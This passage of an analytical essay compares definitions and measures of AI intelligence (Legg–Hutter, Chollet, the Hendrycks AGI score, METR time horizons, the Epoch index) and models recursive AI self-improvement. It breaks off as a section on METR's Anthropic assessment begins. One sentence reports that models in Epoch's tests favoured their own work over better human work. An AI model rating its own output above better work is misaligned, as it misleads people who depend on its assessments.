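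A quantity that nobody can compute may still be well defined. The weights are a more serious problem, because they depend on program length, which depends on the language used, or what Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine". Changing the reference machine changes each weight by at most a fixed factor, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. For example, Deep Blue could score well if the reference machine had chess built in as a very short command. Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem, but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines. But Leike and Hutter (2015) later concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure is "entirely subjective".

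*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but objects to favouring simple ones at all. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made a related point in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The formula identifies the agent that does best on average when problems come up with certain probabilities. Easwaran finds it implausible that anything could be universally intelligent in this sense unless one set of probabilities is objectively correct.

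### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argues that tests of skill don't measure this, because developers can produce almost any skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data, and neither shows how the system would cope with something new.

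Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn an unfamiliar game until they play it equally well. One needs ten practice games and the other ten million. They would get the same score on a test of playing strength, but by Chollet's definition the program that needed ten games is much more intelligent.

A fair comparison of systems has to account for how much each one knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks were from those it had already met. Chollet therefore wants tests to assume only the knowledge people seem to be born with. Infants expect objects to hold together and persist, expect some things to pursue goals, and have a basic sense of small numbers and of space. A test built on this knowledge would avoid words, learned symbols such as arrows, and games that people might have practised.

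*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark based on these ideas, places people and machines in the same unfamiliar game-like environments and measures efficiency by how many moves each needs to solve an environment on the first encounter. A system beats the benchmark if, on average, it is at least as efficient as people in environments its developers have never seen. Counting moves gives people and machines a common unit, but it leaves out how much computation a machine does between moves.

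Legg and Hutter had argued against including computational efficiency in the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. But their formula does reward agents that learn quickly from experience, so they are closer to Chollet than this example suggests. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes what seems a sensible middle position. It accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything we mean by the word reduces to it.

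Chollet does not claim to have found a universal scale either. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but even a very fit person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thought has similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but at finding the longest, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet concludes that a test of general intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, which for now should be the range that matters to people. He calls the value of one range over another "entirely subjective", the same words Leike and Hutter used about the universal measure.

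### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult. They avoid the problem of infinitely many environments by using a short list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. They adapted tests for each of ten broad abilities and gave each ability 10 points, so a score of 100 means AGI.

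| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, so these scores are more useful for understanding the method than for judging how far AI has come. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers partly hide such gaps with workarounds. For example, developers put a whole project's documents into the model's working memory because it cannot learn the project over several weeks, as an employee would.

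One advantage of the method is that psychologists settled the list of abilities before anyone was arguing about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a developer therefore cannot quietly drop an ability after seeing a model fail at it. Hendrycks and colleagues, not psychologists, chose the equal weights. They did so to prioritize breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

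The total depends heavily on the weights. If storing memories counted for half the score and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57 to about 32. If only knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted, it would score about 97. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that speed should count towards general intelligence in a system that can't retain anything between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average. A geometric mean, for instance, multiplies the ten scores together before taking a root, so a single zero would reduce both models' totals to zero.

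An ability left off the list gets no weight. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory abilities, including touch and smell, that appear in an earlier version of the psychological theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensory and motor ability half of the total, so a program with perfect marks for reasoning and none for sensing and moving would score 50%.

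Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia that made it far less useful than one would expect from that score. They recommend publishing all ten scores, which is good advice, but ten scores do not rank people and machines in a single order.

### How the weights can reverse a ranking

The following example uses two invented systems, A and B, with scores out of 100. A is somewhat like a current AI model, and B is somewhat like a capable person.

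| Ability | A | B | Office weights | Workshop weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 90 | 50 | 40% | 10% |
| Factual knowledge | 90 | 60 | 30% | 20% |
| Learning on the job | 20 | 80 | 20% | 30% |
| Handling objects | 10 | 90 | 10% | 40% |
| Total for A | | | 68 | 37 |
| Total for B | | | 63 | 77 |

With the office weights, A scores 36 + 27 + 4 + 1 = 68 and B scores 20 + 18 + 16 + 9 = 63. With the workshop weights, B scores 40 points more than A. Only the weights have changed, and both sets would suit somebody's purposes, so there is no fact about which system is more intelligent overall.

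Equal weights would not be neutral either, because how much each ability counts would depend on how we divide up the list. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing and retrieving long-term memories as separate abilities, so long-term memory gets 20 points. If they had combined the two, it might have received 10.

Better measurement can solve part of the problem. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) grades tasks on 18 dimensions by the share of people who could do them, from nearly everyone at level 0 to a tiny fraction at level 5, so a score on any one dimension has a clear meaning. But combining the scores would still require deciding how much weight to give, say, metacognition relative to knowledge.

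Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against a single scale in general. Suppose an elaborate model scores a system's intelligence at 3.56. They argue that there will always be another model that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. They also think that "human-level" is a poor reference point, because it favours whatever our species is good at. Language comes easily to us, but we are slow at arithmetic and can hold very little in working memory.

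Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish "familiar" from "strange" intelligence, instead of using a scale from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that its behavior or inner workings resemble ours. AI is strange in both respects, and they expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make.

Neither a single absurd error nor a high IQ score shows whether a model has general intelligence. Optical illusions similarly fool people, but they do not show that people lack general intelligence. IQ tests predict other abilities in people because human abilities tend to go together, and that pattern need not hold in a machine.

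Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney also deny that human and machine intelligence lie on one scale. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask how far apart the two are.

There is some evidence that AI systems can be placed on one scale. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many of the systems' capabilities rise together with the amount of computing used in their first stage of training. This helps explain why indexes that merge many benchmarks can rank models sensibly. But a scale that works for models and another that works for people need not combine into one that works for both. Runners and swimmers can each be ranked by their times, but those times don't settle whether a given runner is a better athlete than a given swimmer.

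Some comparisons are possible. Easwaran thinks that people and some artificial systems have "different ranges of generality", but still considers people clearly more general than thermostats. The argument about weights is strongest when each side is better at something important, as people and AI systems now are.

### The claim that AI already has human-level intelligence

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026), all at the University of California San Diego, answered yes to the question in the title of their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They start from clear cases rather than a score, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not. From these they conclude that general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.

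Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence for general intelligence, as Johnson, writing for their university, explains. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. The next is expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that language models had reached the lower two levels. They argued that we should not require machines to reach the highest, since we credit ordinary people with general intelligence without it. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make their case considerably stronger, at least for mathematics.

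Four months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had scored GPT-5 at 57 out of 100. The two groups disagree mainly about what general intelligence requires. Hendrycks and colleagues include the ability to store new memories and to do simple tasks quickly. Chen and colleagues argue that slow learning does not rule out intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who reached it in a year. They also do not require autonomy or a body, pointing out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

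Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed a tension in this argument. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but they dismiss the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. If controlling a body involves cognition, as many psychologists think, then Chen and colleagues have disregarded some human cognitive tasks.

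In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) raises the deeper objection that Chen and colleagues never say what distinguishes intelligence from a good imitation of it. A miner who defined gold as "a yellow metal" could not use that definition to show that a nugget was gold and not pyrite. Similarly, Feser argues, a definition that a simulation of intelligence could satisfy cannot show that AI is intelligent.

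Feser takes intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He holds that computers cannot do this because they respond to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. He compares AI to stage magic. However good the tricks become, we know they are not real magic because we know what kind of methods magicians use.

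Feser is right that performance does not settle every question about a mind. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who also commented at Daily Nous, gives a clearer example. In principle, an enormous table of prepared answers could produce a perfect conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. How a system produces its answers is therefore relevant to whether it is intelligent.

But Feser's own argument assumes much of what it needs to prove. When Catholic World Report republished the essay, one reader objected that Feser had offered no way to tell real intelligence from a sophisticated simulation. A reader of Feser's blog gave the best reply, making Chalmers's point that very capable machines would have the same practical effects whether or not they were truly intelligent. The same reader asked how people learn what words mean when they too have only physical evidence, such as sounds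 and other people's behaviour. Without an answer, it is hard to see why processing physical signals should rule out understanding in a machine but not in a child.

The comparison with magic is also weaker than it looks. A magician only appears to saw an assistant in half, but a machine that proves a theorem really has proved it. A simulation of reasoning that reliably reaches correct new conclusions serves the purpose of reasoning, even if it lacks something else we value in human thought.

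Experiments can partly show what happens inside the machine. Cameron Buckner, another philosopher in the Daily Nous discussion, pointed out that researchers can alter a model's internal activity and observe the effects. Some of this work suggests that models carry out step-by-step procedures. This evidence cannot refute Feser's view that no computation could amount to understanding, but it counts against treating models as giant tables of answers.

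### Superintelligence without a single scale

A system could be superintelligent even if there is no single scale of intelligence. If it is better than people at every ability on a list, it is ahead overall however the abilities are weighted, because each ability adds to its lead or, if its weight is zero, adds nothing. We do not need to know how many points of mathematics are worth a point of memory, because we compare mathematics only with mathematics and memory only with memory.

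GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is almost of this kind. In the scores above, GPT-5 is ahead on seven abilities and tied on three, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The size of the lead depends on the weights, and the lead disappears if only the three tied abilities count.

A single weakness is enough to lose this guarantee, since someone could put all the weight on that ability. In practice, a small weakness may not matter much. Suppose a machine scores 30 points higher than the best people on three abilities and 10 points lower on a fourth. People come out ahead only if the fourth ability has more than three-quarters of the total weight. That supports definitions like Bostrom's, which allow a few minor weaknesses. It is less clear that they should allow a weakness like amnesia, which would affect the machine's performance at many other tasks.

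The list of environments also has to be limited. Leike and Hutter proved that if it includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent can do at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. There is always some environment that rewards foolishness, as in one of Legg and Hutter's examples. A stranger offers you a series of $10 notes and hands one over each time you say yes, but will shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth. An intelligent person learns to say yes and dies, while someone too dim to notice the pattern may survive.

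Even the theoretically ideal agent would do worse than ordinary software at some practical tasks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by Hutter's universal agent, because it would start with no knowledge of Earth, whereas Google's self-driving system already had a good deal. Superintelligence therefore has to mean being better at tasks people care about, under real conditions.

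Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that machines will achieve even this, and expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from ours. That is a reasonable guess about the near future, but it does not follow from their argument against a single scale. A machine's abilities could remain very uneven even if all of them exceeded the human level. Chess programs, for example, now beat every human player without using human methods.

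Without a single scale for human and machine intelligence, a claim that superintelligence is near has to be about particular abilities. Someone who makes that claim should be able to name the important tasks that people still do better and show that machines are catching up quickly at each of them.

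## What does measured progress show?

Most arguments about the pace of AI rely on two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen quickly and fairly steadily for several years. But both are based mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and the best models are noticeably worse at work that people have to judge.

### METR's time horizon

The evaluation group METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and it usually works several times faster than the person.

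Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of task length. The curve has this form:

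P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the model's horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, was only about 70 minutes. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third. The model would have a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 40-hour one. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but METR does not publish such figures because a few broken tasks could change them greatly.

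A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table's figures for models up to GPT-5 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Those for the next three models come from METR's data file, as quoted in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The Mythos figures come from METR's May 2026 update.

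| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

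From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. For recent models the usual figure is a doubling every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same figure. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

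The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take people eight hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For Opus 4.6, Lee found a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. An error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the times are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

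The same multiple of human time can also represent different increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was less impressive than it looked on the graph, and growth since then has been more difficult to achieve.

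Critics have mostly objected to the choice of tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its sample of people is small and biased. A program scores every task, none involves working with or against anyone else, and few penalize mistakes. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that software is only one kind of work. METR agrees with much of this. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

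METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

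### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, covers more kinds of task by merging many benchmarks into one number. A simple average of scores would not work, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Examiners face the same problem when students sit different exams, and Epoch uses their solution, a statistical method called item response theory. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which has this formula:

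Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the known scores. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

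WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope (0.21, compared with 0.08). As a model's capability score rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well when their capability is near 145.4, but poorly when it is far above or below that.

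In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record index score of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. By the index's formula, a model at 169 should score 99.3% on ARC-AGI and one at 174 should score 99.8%, so ARC-AGI can no longer tell the best models apart, and the index depends on a supply of harder benchmarks.

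The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have gone from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 by November 2026, so Fable 5.2 is somewhat ahead of the trend.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a gain of fourteen points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, very close to METR's figure. This match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the rule comes from comparing the same models on both measures.

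The scale has no natural zero, so the scores do not show that Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5. It also has no mark for human level. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tries to add one by splitting the index into four abilities and including human scores. It found that models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though it says this may reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. Models were reaching the level of skilled generalists at working as agents. On reasoning about unfamiliar problems, they had probably passed the average person but not human experts, whom they would overtake in 2027 or 2028 if the trend stayed linear. Four of the ten runs of the analysis favoured a different placement of the human groups, which would move those dates by a few months to years. Comparing people and machines one ability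 at a time also avoids some of the problems of using a single scale for both.

### How far away is a month-long task?

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times Mythos's 16 hours, so reaching it would take 3.4 more doublings. The table also gives figures for 80% success, starting from Mythos's 3.1 hours.

| Success rate | Doublings needed | If each takes four months | If each takes seven months |
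| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 80% | 5.8 | 23 months | 40 months |

If progress continues from May 2026 at the faster rate, models would succeed at month-long tasks half the time by July 2027. At the slower rate, they would do so by May 2028. They would reach 80% success nine months later at the faster rate, in April 2028, and 16 months later at the slower rate, in September 2029.

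Errors in the starting point have a fairly small effect. If METR's estimate of Mythos's horizon were 2.3 times the true value, a model would need 1.2 extra doublings, which would add five months at the faster rate and about eight at the slower one.

The choice of tasks matters more. The calculation uses self-contained software problems with a clear test of success, given to someone new to the project. A month of an employee's work usually also includes finding out what colleagues want, changing the plan, and deciding whether the result is any good. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

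Extrapolating also assumes that the causes of past growth will continue, above all the rapid increase in computing used for training. The doublings would probably take longer if money, chips or electricity became scarce, and they could take less time if AI sped up AI research enough. The seven-month and four-month lines are a reasonable range to plan around, but they don't account for either possibility.

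### Research calculations in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence of how strong current models are. The researchers asked specialists in theoretical physics for problems related to current research, with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and not publicly available. They collected 50, on topics from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but physicists in neighbouring fields would take much longer, and probably no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

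One problem is about how information escapes from a kind of black hole in four dimensions. A published paper covers the five-dimensional case. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, and write a program to solve them, taking care where ordinary numerical methods fail. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Two of the weaker AI agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake that would be obvious to an expert.

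With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. Chandra and colleagues at first thought GPT-6 Astra had made several more errors, but when they checked with the specialists, they found the mistakes were in the human solutions.

Without web access, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each solved 46 problems. Some of the problems depend on formulas that a person would have to look up, so the models had evidently memorised large parts of the physics literature. Each agent took the test only once, so a difference of two or three problems could be luck. Some contributors also used AI to help with their own solutions. Neither point casts much doubt on the main result, that the best agents now match world experts at well-defined calculations and cover far more fields than any one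 person.

Chandra and colleagues describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends a known result. Before physicists reach a calculation of this kind in research, they have to build a theory, ask an interesting question about it, and turn the question into something they can calculate. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still worth doing. Chandra and colleagues say their impression, from experience rather than measurement, is that agents are poor at changing direction like this and, when asked for new problems, dwell on details that people find uninteresting. This fits what METR found when it asked models to design evaluations.

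### Work that people have to judge

Epoch AI ran a very different test, using tasks from its own work. An earlier Epoch article, *How close is AI to taking my job*, had tried the idea on three tasks that its staff had done, chosen because they needed long planning, creativity and taste. Epoch published the larger test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, on 17 November 2026. Staff graded the output of six recent models by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

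No model met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's own index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also favoured their own work over better work by people.

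A model can average 82% and still pass nothing because good work has to get many things right at once. If a report has 20 separate requirements and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. A physics problem with one numerical answer also takes many correct steps, but the model can notice a mistake when, for example, a program crashes or two methods disagree. It gets no such signal when it puts the wrong finding first in a report.

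Training probably widens the difference. Models have improved fastest at calculation and programming, where automatic checks can supply the reward. Rewarding good judgment is harder, because people disagree about it and may learn only years later whether a research direction was good.

Other tests from 2026 show the same pattern. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a benchmark of office work in which the best model, Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that could be found only by combining several sources. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* says that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and that its remaining gaps are harder to describe than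 the simple errors of earlier models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, which makes its weak result at Epoch less puzzling.

Epoch's test measures performance at a single point in time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more useful for judging the pace of progress because it tracks agents on the company's own research tasks over several months. From March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

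If we fit METR's kind of curve to those figures, the agents' 50% horizon was a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. This estimate is rough because the figures cover only two ranges of task length. The horizon is much shorter than METR's, but it grew at a similar pace.

Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from similar data. Naam estimates that AI can complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, and Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates implied. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Someone who knows the project well might finish up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as much shorter inside a company, but this cannot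 account for all of a gap of more than thirtyfold. Agents seem to be improving quickly at tasks they complete about half the time, but more slowly at completing tasks reliably.

### Measuring beyond the human level

A model with a month-long horizon would succeed half the time at tasks that take a competent specialist a month, so it would not be superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues' definition involves problems on which large groups of experts spend ten years. Ten years of one person's work is about 20,000 hours, just over ten doublings from 16 hours. Horizons would reach that length in about three and a half or six years, depending on which of the two growth rates holds. But nobody has timed people on a set of ten-year tasks, and judging a model's success at them would take a long time. METR also counts only work that people cannot easily split up, so its measure leaves out what a large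 team achieves by dividing a problem.

Time horizons are also limited because they measure tasks by how long people take to complete them. No such time exists for a problem that no person has solved, so METR's graph does not include AI's recent proofs of famous open conjectures, which are probably the strongest evidence of superhuman ability so far.

The Epoch index can keep rising past human level as long as someone can write questions that the best models fail and knows the right answers. TheoPhysEval shows how difficult that is becoming, since a model exposed errors in the specialists' own answers. Mathematicians can use software to check a proof that no person could have found. But the only check on a model's choice of research question, or of a report's main finding, is the opinion of people who are good at making such choices. Epoch's staff could grade the models with some confidence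 because they could still do the work better themselves. If models overtake them, a low grade might mean that the model was wrong or that the grader missed the point, and the test alone would not show which.

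## How much could AI speed up its own development?

By November 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI had sped up AI research at Anthropic, perhaps enough to double the company's rate of progress. Public data do not yet show whether such a speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good's argument of 1965 has three premises and two conclusions:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass every person at all intellectual activities.
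2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and could improve on themselves in turn.
5. Therefore, there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two. The argument also works with a weaker assumption, since the machine needs only to beat people at AI research. It could be unable to raise children or settle quarrels and still start the process.

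The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5, because each machine could be better than the last even as the improvements shrink. If the first redesign added 10 points on some scale and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach 20. Chalmers saw this gap and added the premise that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Whether that premise holds for AI research is an empirical question.

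### When self-improvement accelerates

Economists have a simple equation for how research produces progress, which can test Good's conclusion:

growth rate of A = c × R^a × A^(−b)

A is AI capability, R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent a determines how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up growth by 41%, since some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, each doubling of capability cuts the growth rate by 29% for the same amount of effort.

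A has to be a quantity that can double, which rules out scores on the Epoch index. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR uses "effective compute", which is the computing power developers use for training multiplied by the savings from better methods. If a new method needs half as much computing power to produce an equally good model, effective compute doubles.

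As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Growth in A is steady when the extra staff just make up for the harder ideas. If AI does the research, R rises in proportion to A, and the equation reduces to:

growth rate of A = c × A^(a−b)

Growth now accelerates only if a is greater than b. If a − b is 0.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long. If the first takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months and the third about nine. The times add up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or 7.7 years, by which point A would be infinite. Since that can't happen, something missing from the equation, such as a shortage of chips or a physical limit, would have to slow growth first, but capability could have grown enormously by then.

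If a − b is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, but capability still grows without limit.

| a − b | Second doubling | First ten doublings | First twenty doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.87 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 years | 20 years | 101 years |

Ten doublings are about a thousandfold increase and twenty are about a millionfold, so small differences in the exponents have large effects. Good's conclusion fails only if b is at least as large as a. A critic who shows that ideas are getting harder to find has shown only that b is above zero.

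Progress can also speed up without exploding. When AI takes over work that people used to do, research effort jumps, and so does growth, whatever the exponents are. The exponents determine how growth changes after that.

### Computing power as a second input

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and even a very clever machine cannot quickly build a chip factory. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said that shortages of memory chips and other components were limiting how fast AI could grow, as Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports. With K for the computing power available for experiments, the equation becomes:

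growth rate of A = c × R^a × K^k × A^(−b)

Suppose a and k are both 0.4 and b is 0.6. If AI could multiply chips as easily as researchers, the exponents would sum to 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, and each doubling would take less time than the last. If AI multiplies only researchers, the sum is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and each doubling takes longer.

In practice, companies keep buying chips. If K doubled every year in this example, capability would settle into doubling every six months. With human researchers whose number also doubled every year, it would double every nine months. Automation would therefore make progress permanently 50% faster, but it would not cause an intelligence explosion.

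The equation may overestimate how much AI could speed up its own development, because it assumes that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If every promising idea needs a large experiment, a million extra researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. But AI can also get more out of a fixed supply of chips by writing more efficient code and choosing more informative experiments.

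### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the size of the present speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing data and internal surveys, and held about fifteen interviews.

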